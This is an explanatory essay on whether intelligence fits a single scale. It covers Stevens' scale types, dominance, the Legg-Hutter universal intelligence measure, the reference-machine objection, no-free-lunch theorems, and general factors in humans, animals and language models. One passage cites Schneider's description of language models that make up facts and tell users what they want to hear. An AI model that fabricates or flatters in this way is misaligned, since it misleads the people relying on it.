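# Whether Intelligence Fits a Single Scale, and How AI Could Cross a Threshold Without a Definition of It

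## What it means to rank intelligence on a scale

Intelligence, in everyday use, is whatever lets a creature learn, reason, solve problems and get what it wants. People commonly treat it as a quantity that a dog has more of than a beetle, and a person more of than a dog. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build intelligent machines, and people who discuss the results usually put the machines on the same scale, below humans at first and then, perhaps soon, above them. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether such a scale exists and what a position on it would mean.

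Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage in which the writer Tim Urban depicts intelligence as a staircase. A machine two steps above humans would exceed them by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, and a machine near the top would exceed them by as much as humans exceed ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, draws intelligence as a horizontal line in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. Mouse, chimpanzee, "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

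Heads of AI companies talk in the same way. In July 2026 Elon Musk forecast that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). In December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that governments would need to limit how intelligent models become relative to people (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

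In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "linear model" for the shared assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The model concerns the ranking of abilities and implies nothing about how fast they grow. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence is putting intelligence on the vertical axis of a graph, and so relies on the linear model.

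Ranking humans above apes and machines above humans requires only an order. Urban's staircase also requires distances, because its steps are of equal height. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter agree on the order but disagree about the gaps, which makes sense only if the gaps have sizes. Musk's forecast requires the most, because a "sum" of human intelligence exists only if one person's intelligence can be added to another's, as weights can.

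### What intelligence is

People often confuse three questions: what intelligence is, whether all minds can be ranked by it, and whether it can be measured in units. Answering one doesn't settle the others.

There is no shortage of definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered more than 70, and they quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts asked for one. In a longer article of the same year the two AI researchers admitted that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", a line that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. Three of the leading candidates are short enough to state in a sentence each:

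- Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the system knew at the start and how much experience it has had.
- The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

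These three definitions can rank the same systems differently, even if Legg and Hutter are right that many of the definitions in their collection mean the same thing in different words. A program that plays fifty games superbly after practising each for the equivalent of several thousand years achieves many goals. It may still do poorly on Chollet's definition, because unlimited training data lets a developer raise a system's skill as far as desired without making it any better at learning. Intelligence tests give a third result. Language models already score above the human average on some of them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. They argue that the puzzles in such tests at best correlate with wider abilities in humans, and that nobody can assume the same of a machine.

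People who define intelligence in similar ways can still disagree about whether it can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's wording. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no single scale could capture it without arbitrary choices, while Legg and Hutter built a formal measure that gives every agent one number.

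### Four kinds of scale

The meaning of a number depends on the rule used to assign it. The standard account of these rules comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens thought their dispute was really about the word "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and sorted the resulting scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

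| Scale | What the numbers convey | What one may do to them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Swap any label for another | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, raw exam marks |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
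| Ratio | Also equal ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Absolute temperature, length |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Ratios of Celsius temperatures aren't meaningful because they depend on where the scale puts its zero. The Celsius reading on a 20-degree day is twice that on a 10-degree day, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. Differences can be compared on either scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 in Fahrenheit as well. On the absolute scale, where zero is the lowest possible temperature, ratios are also meaningful, and the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

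Exam marks carry less information than they seem to. A table that Stevens published in 1959, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal. It puts standard scores, which express each result as a distance from the average, under interval scales with a question mark. Suppose three pupils get 40, 60 and 75. The gap between the bottom two is 20 marks and the gap between the top two is 15. Squaring the marks gives 1,600, 3,600 and 5,625, which keeps the pupils in the same order but makes the top gap larger, at 2,025 against 2,000. If the exam established only who did better than whom, both sets of marks represent its results equally well, and there is no fact about which gap is bigger. A mark of 30 also doesn't show twice the knowledge that a mark of 15 does. That comparison needs a true zero, as the textbook *Introductory Statistics* explains, and a pupil who gets every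 question wrong may still know something about the subject.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, and added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use his scheme to guide data analysis ignore both the old criticisms of it and several decades of newer methods. Stevens himself did not object to researchers averaging ordinal scores, since this often leads to useful results. But numbers that record only an order cannot show how far apart things are, whichever statistics one permits.

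If intelligence is only ordinal, meaning that minds can be ranked but the distances between them can't be measured, then the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hofstadter about Einstein has no right answer. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and that a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs than theirs do from each other. But this compares brain designs, and two brains with nearly identical designs might still differ a great deal in what they can do.

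### Dominance and partial order

Suppose that only three abilities matter and that someone has scored a chimpanzee, a human and a machine on each. The numbers are invented.

| | Calculation | Language | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The human is better than the chimpanzee at all three abilities, so the human dominates the chimpanzee. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at one or more. Judging dominance does not require a common unit for calculation and language, or a view about which matters more. Rescaling the scores does not change the result as long as the order within each ability stays the same.

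Neither the human nor the machine dominates the other, because the machine is better at two of the abilities and worse at the third. The same is true of the machine and the chimpanzee. This is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking because each member is better at something. A single scale places every intelligent system above, below or level with every other.

One can force a ranking by choosing a weight for each ability. With equal weights, the machine averages about 6.7 and the human 6, so the machine is "smarter". If handling objects counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, the machine drops to 5.5 and the human wins. The human comes out ahead whenever handling objects gets more than three-sevenths of the weight. A weighted average also assumes that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, not just their order. If every score is squared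 before applying the weights that favoured the human, the machine wins by 42.5 to 36, although the rankings on each ability are unchanged.

Even without dominance, some rankings are more reasonable than others. On the original scores, the chimpanzee ranks above the machine only if handling objects carries more than six-sevenths of the weight, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which that would be sensible. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of two siblings. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer as to who is smarter. If one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it "starts to seem a little silly" to call them equals. Neither sibling dominates the other, but nearly every plausible set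 of weights ranks the one with two thousand advantages higher, which is enough for many practical purposes.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Three terms name regions of the supposed line. Narrow AI is a system that does one specific job, or a small range of jobs, that once required human intelligence. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played better chess than any human, but people place it below humans on the line because it could do nothing else. So the line mixes how well a system performs with how many kinds of task it can do.

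Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities roughly as broad and as strong as a human's. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Definitions vary. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which depends on what the labour market values as much as on cognitive ability. People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, partly because they define it differently.

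The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had described a similar "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.

AGI and superintelligence can be defined without a single scale, although the terms usually appear as points on one. The definitions compare humans and machines ability by ability, then count the abilities at which the machine meets the standard. Good's machine outperforms every human at all intellectual work, and Bostrom's comes close to doing so. If the three abilities above were the only cognitive tasks, the machine with scores of 9, 9 and 2 would pass DeepMind's test, because two out of three is "most", but fail Bostrom's. Both results can be reached without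 deciding how intelligent the machine is overall.

### Thresholds without a definition

A recurring argument in writing about the risks of AI is that AI could pass a threshold that matters a great deal, even one that leaves humans at a disadvantage, while people are still arguing about what intelligence is. A threshold here is any stated minimum of ability or effect that a system either meets or doesn't. A machine's effect on the world depends on what it can do, whether or not people agree on a definition of intelligence.

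*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. Humans also made fire long before they understood combustion, so people may be able to build intelligence without understanding what it is. The word does seem to refer to something, since over the past thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. AI could also cross a threshold that has no sharp boundary. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the same website, observes that computers did not reach human-level chess on any exact day, but had clearly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

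CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, seems to start from the opposite view, that you can't measure something without defining it or track it without measuring it. Saying that an object "moved 5" is useless without knowing whether that means metres or feet, and no one could enforce a speed limit without units. This is a real problem for Altman's proposal, since a government that wants to cap intelligence relative to people has to write down what it is capping. But the chapter's solution is to measure particular capabilities instead of "intelligence", and it cites the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's advice to do the same when discussing risk. A regulator needs to define only the ability it regulates, which is less demanding than defining intelligence.

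The fire comparison shows only that something can cause harm before anyone has defined it. It gives no reason to think that machines will come to outmatch humans across the abilities that count, or that people would fare badly if they did. Anyone who drops the single scale can no longer reach those conclusions just by saying that the machine will be "smarter". They have to name the abilities and explain why humans who fell behind in them would lose control over what happens to them.

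## Whether a single ranking is possible in principle

The case that Chilson and Schwitzgebel make against a single scale builds on their goal-based definition of intelligence, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A system can be good at reaching one type of goal in one type of environment and bad at reaching another type somewhere else.
2. On any reasonable count, there are very many types of goal and environment.
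3. There is no uniquely correct list of these types, and no uniquely correct set of weights for them.
4. A single ranking needs both a list and a set of weights.
5. So any single ranking depends on arbitrary choices.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Humans cope well in only a narrow range of places, and almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

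The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who divides cognition into task types, weights them, scores a system on each and combines the results. The system's intelligence might be 3.56 under Model X, but some Model Y will always be about as plausible and give a very different number. Taking human strengths as the standard would settle which task types to include, but apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard. It isn't even clear that recognizing objects in a cluttered room belongs under the same heading as solving verbal puzzles.

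Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a complete ranking of systems but leaves a partial order. If plausible models rank two systems differently, any ranking of that pair is arbitrary, but if they all give the same order, it doesn't matter which model one picks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

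If intelligence has many dimensions, AI need not resemble a human at any stage of its development. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either, since even an octopus is an animal that looks for food and mates. An intelligence can be familiar in its behaviour or in the mechanisms behind that behaviour. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, checks only for familiar behaviour.

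A strange intelligence makes mistakes that no human would. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways people wouldn't notice and cause an image classifier to mislabel it. On the multidimensional view, a mistake such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in humans. If intelligence were a single scale, the same mistake would put the system far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to image features that people can't see.

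The idea builds on *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, in which the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds humans in some abilities and has significant deficits in others. Her examples are the large language models (LLMs) of the time, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. She contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", meaning AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches that of a normal human. Even if engineers repaired every deficit she lists, they would also have to "dumb down" the models' superhuman skills to make them strict AGI. So AI might reach superintelligence without ever being humanlike, and people waiting for humanlike AI as a warning sign may never see it.

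Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, denying that intelligence is like a mountain with a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. On a single scale, a system that climbs steadily from below humans to above them must at some point equal them overall, just as every hiker on the way to a summit passes the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. In a partial order, a machine can start behind humans at everything, overtake them in one ability after another and end up ahead in all of them without ever being their equal overall.

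### A weight for every environment

The third premise is a negative claim, that no list and no set of weights is privileged, and the way to test it is to look at the best candidate. The boldest comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who turned their verbal definition of intelligence into a formula. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. They think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern. An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

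Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that picks the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
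| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

This supplies both things that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say are missing. The list contains every computable environment, and the weights follow from a rule that doesn't refer to humans. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

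Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because nobody can spread weight evenly over infinitely many environments. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation in cases like this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

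On this scale, Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and mostly repeats them, scores higher. The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses. So even if this scale is the right one, humans may not rank where people who talk about "smarter than human" AI assume they do.

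No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. But a quantity can exist even if people can only estimate it, so this is not an objection in principle.

### The choice of reference machine

K also raises an objection in principle, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. But K is in the exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024, and different environments can shift by different amounts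 within the limit.

A toy case with two environments shows what this can do to a ranking.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total with weights 3/4 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

With the first set of weights, agent A scores 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.65 and ranks as more intelligent than B. With the weights swapped, B is well ahead, although neither agent has changed. A leads whenever the first environment has more than 7/12 of the weight. If that environment's program is one bit shorter than the other's, it gets 2/3 of the weight and A wins, but B wins on a machine where the program is one bit longer.

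Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Leike and Hutter take AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible according to one reference machine, and describe an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a second reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it gets, say, 99.9 per cent of the weight. The same AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, any agent that a computer could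 run, including one that does nothing, can be given a score as close as one likes to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective".

They also call the machines in some of their proofs unnatural, so while the result shows that no ranking holds on every reference machine, sensible machines may still mostly agree, as Legg and Hutter hope. But someone would have to say which machines are sensible. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to identify them by how easily universal machines imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable answer. One could require the chosen machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of standard.

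In more recent work, Hutter accepts that simplicity is relative. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity, given a suitable language. They replace absolute simplicity with simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the predictor already has access to. For example, the words "text of *Hamlet*" completely describe the play only to someone who has memorized it. Their subject is prediction, but if a measure of intelligence used the same idea to set its weights, each vantage point could have its own ranking.

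Ranking agents by dominance needs no weights, but it can't produce a universal ranking either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Suppose two agents first act differently in some situation. One environment leads both agents to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, while another environment does the reverse. Even a chess champion therefore doesn't dominate a thermostat across all computable environments. Comparisons by dominance work only over a shorter list of abilities, which someone has to choose.

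### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Critics have also objected to universal intelligence by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. According to one of them, if every possible learning problem counts equally, all learners do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the reason with an example. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. If all of them are equally likely, no method of guessing is right more than one time in 19. Most people would guess 0, but that is better than other guesses only if rules like "the output equals the input" are more likely than the rest. Experience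 with earlier rules doesn't help unless one assumes that the next rule will resemble them, which is also an assumption about which rules are more likely.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that learning can be general only relative to some distribution of tasks. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's fourth premise. Anyone who ranks learners has to weight the problems, and the only weighting that looks perfectly fair ranks all learners equally.

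As Legg and Hutter reply, the theorems don't refute their measure, because it doesn't weight all problems equally. The theorems also don't show that all learners are equally good in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all the problems in the equal-weight average are patternless noise, from which nothing could learn, whereas real data have a lot of structure, much of it shared between fields. They took tables of data on topics such as online clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into images and fed them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the images looked nothing like photographs.

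There is good reason to give structured problems more weight than noise. Doing so rules out many sets of weights but leaves more than one, because agents in the same structured world can face different problems, as a dolphin and an accountant do.

### "Smarter than humans" and larger than humans

In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. If it were a single dimension, he says, it should be possible to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, but science has no such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less capable in other ways.

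The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog. Felten splits Kelly's sentence into two claims, that machine intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. He treats the first as an open question and argues that the second doesn't follow from it. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so we can call them better center fielders without a formula for combining the skills.

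This is another case of dominance, and it refutes Kelly's inference. Kelly also predicts that no single AI will do everything we do better than we do. That prediction can be true or false only if the comparison is meaningful. He reasons that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't match specialized machines at their own jobs. But a general machine could be worse than the specialized machine for each task and still be better than humans at all of them.

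A reader commenting on Felten's post raises a better objection: people know what skills center field requires but may not understand the components of intelligence as well. Leike and Hutter's result on dominance lends this some support, since the comparison works only once someone has listed the skills. But the list can be useful without being complete. A machine that beat people at every skill on a long and sensible list would be smarter than them in a reasonable sense, even if it lacked a skill that wasn't on the list, such as finding acorns.

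*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied reasoning like Kelly's on 1 April 2017, a few weeks before his essay appeared. It offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and people who talk about supersized machines never say which. The paper adds that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. It concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

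The joke works because a container ship is plainly larger than a person in height, weight and volume, so nobody has to choose between those measures first. A comparison can be vague and involve many dimensions and still be true, so having more than one dimension doesn't make it meaningless. The parody doesn't show that size, let alone intelligence, has a precise scale. A three-metre ladder is taller than a person but weighs less, and there may be no fact about which is larger. Size is also an easy case because it has a few familiar measures, each with its own unit, that tend to increase together. Whether mental abilities also increase together is an empirical question, and the parody provides no evidence on it.

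### Realists and pluralists

Much of this dispute is between realists and pluralists about intelligence. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find this division throughout the field, often unnoticed by researchers. Realists hold that one universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think that intelligence consists of many different processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing such systems for "intelligence" is impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues stress that these views are the ends of a spectrum and that many researchers fall between them.

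The example of the desert ant shows why the disagreement between pluralists and realists is hard to settle. The ant crosses featureless ground and finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would fail badly in a forest, where an animal that remembered landmarks would do better. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit particular places. Realists answer that the ant and the forest animal are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the description "path planning" and that the ant has no such problem.

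The realist can explain why one kind of neural network can handle so many unrelated subjects, and can note that physics has universal laws despite the variety of things they produce. The pluralist takes seriously how much an ability depends on a body and a setting, and is less likely to mistake human strengths for intelligence itself. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if pluralists count every way of coping that works in its own setting as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

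Realism's weakest claim is that all intelligent systems can be ranked on a single scale. Leike and Hutter's result counts against a ranking that is independent of all choices, but someone who accepts the result can still believe that a single process underlies all intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for this, since different systems might be the best possible under different limits on time or memory, and so need not fall into a single ranking. Pluralism's weakest claim is that comparisons between systems are meaningless. A chess program and a grandmaster may work quite differently and may not be exercising the same ability, but we can still compare how well they play by having them play each other.

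## Whether abilities rise together closely enough for one number

A statistical argument can defend a single scale against the objection that its weights are arbitrary. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything else, most sensible sets of weights give nearly the same ranking.

How well a single number works depends on correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose many people take three tests with equally spread scores. One examiner gives the first test 80 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each, while another gives the last test 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. If the tests are unrelated, the two examiners' totals correlate at only 0.26. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, the totals correlate at 0.84. If every pair correlates at 0.9, the totals correlate at 0.95,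 so the examiners rank people in much the same order despite using different weights.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single underlying variable, g, for general intelligence. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the positive manifold as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

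A common way to boil such scores down to one number is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Three tests then have 3 units of variance between them.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or one could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.
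3. Call this sum the first principal component, and divide its variance by the total.

If all three tests correlate at 0.7, they are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the sum is then

1/3 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.7) = 2.4

where the 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. The first component carries 2.4 of the 3 units, or 80 per cent, and the other two components carry 0.3 each.

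The baseline for that percentage isn't zero, because the first component would account for 33 per cent of the variance in three unrelated tests and 20 per cent in five. Even at 80 per cent, many comparisons between individuals depend on the test. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random will come out in opposite orders on any two of these tests about a quarter of the time. In about 38 per cent of pairs, each person beats the other on at least one of the three tests. A strong general factor makes the choice of weights less important on average, but the order of these pairs still depends on the weights.

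### A summary or a cause

Burkart and colleagues report that g typically explains about 40 per cent of the variance in human test performance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent and distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the first component itself, a statistical regularity, while psychological g is a single capacity supposed to cause the correlations between tests. Spearman thought of this capacity as "mental energy", and the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

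There is good evidence that psychometric g measures something stable and important. It predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own. Independently built sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate above 0.95. But this doesn't show that g has a single cause, and at least three theories explain the positive manifold without one.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests then share about 490 elements, and their scores correlate at 490/700, or 0.7. Three such tests would produce the same 80 per cent as in the example above, even though this mind has no general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another theory, mutualism, in 2006. In this theory, abilities start out independent and come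 to correlate because they help one another develop. Reading, for example, builds vocabulary, and vocabulary makes reading easier. In process overlap theory, different tests call on overlapping sets of mental processes, such as those that control attention.

Anyone who only wants to rank people can ignore these theories, because the correlations are the same whatever produces them. The theories matter when we compare people with a different kind of mind, such as a machine. If one capacity drives every ability, a machine with more of it than we have should beat us at everything. If the correlations come from how human abilities overlap or develop, we have no reason to expect a machine's abilities to be in the same proportions as ours.

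### General factors in other animals

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in animals, and Burkart and colleagues find robust evidence for one in mice. Mice were tested on up to eight tasks, such as running mazes, telling odours apart and learning to avoid a shock, and a single factor usually explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. Mice that scored high on it also did better on tasks designed to test reasoning, and neither fearfulness nor general activity explained the result. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a similar pattern in most of the birds tested, but song sparrows produced two factors.

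A general factor among mice doesn't show where mice rank relative to chimpanzees, which requires comparing species. One analysis that Burkart and colleagues review combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings, with the great apes ahead of all the others. This is some of the best evidence for a scale like Tim Urban's staircase, at least among closely related species. But Burkart and colleagues warn that the first factor explains more variance when a sample is more varied, and this sample ranged from lemur-like primates to gorillas.

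Studies that pool individual animals from several species give weaker support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* used data from 99 primates of seven species on 17 tasks, and the results did not fit one. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores may have hidden a general factor. Another possible reason is that each species has inclinations that help on some tasks and not on others. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, readily extract food from objects.

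Researchers also gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a set of tasks about the physical and social world. Overall, the children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and beat them on the social ones, but the researchers found no general factor in either group. So one group can be ahead of another overall even if abilities don't rise and fall together within either group.

Critics of Burkart and colleagues object to inferring how minds work from correlations between abilities. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) are also concerned about ranking species.

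### Language models as test-takers

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a positive manifold with a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance. They concluded that the factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence, since it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

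Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compares how benchmarks rank the models they share. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because of this agreement. But some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and any two benchmarks will agree closely if the models they share date from 2019 to today, because the newest models beat the oldest at almost everything.

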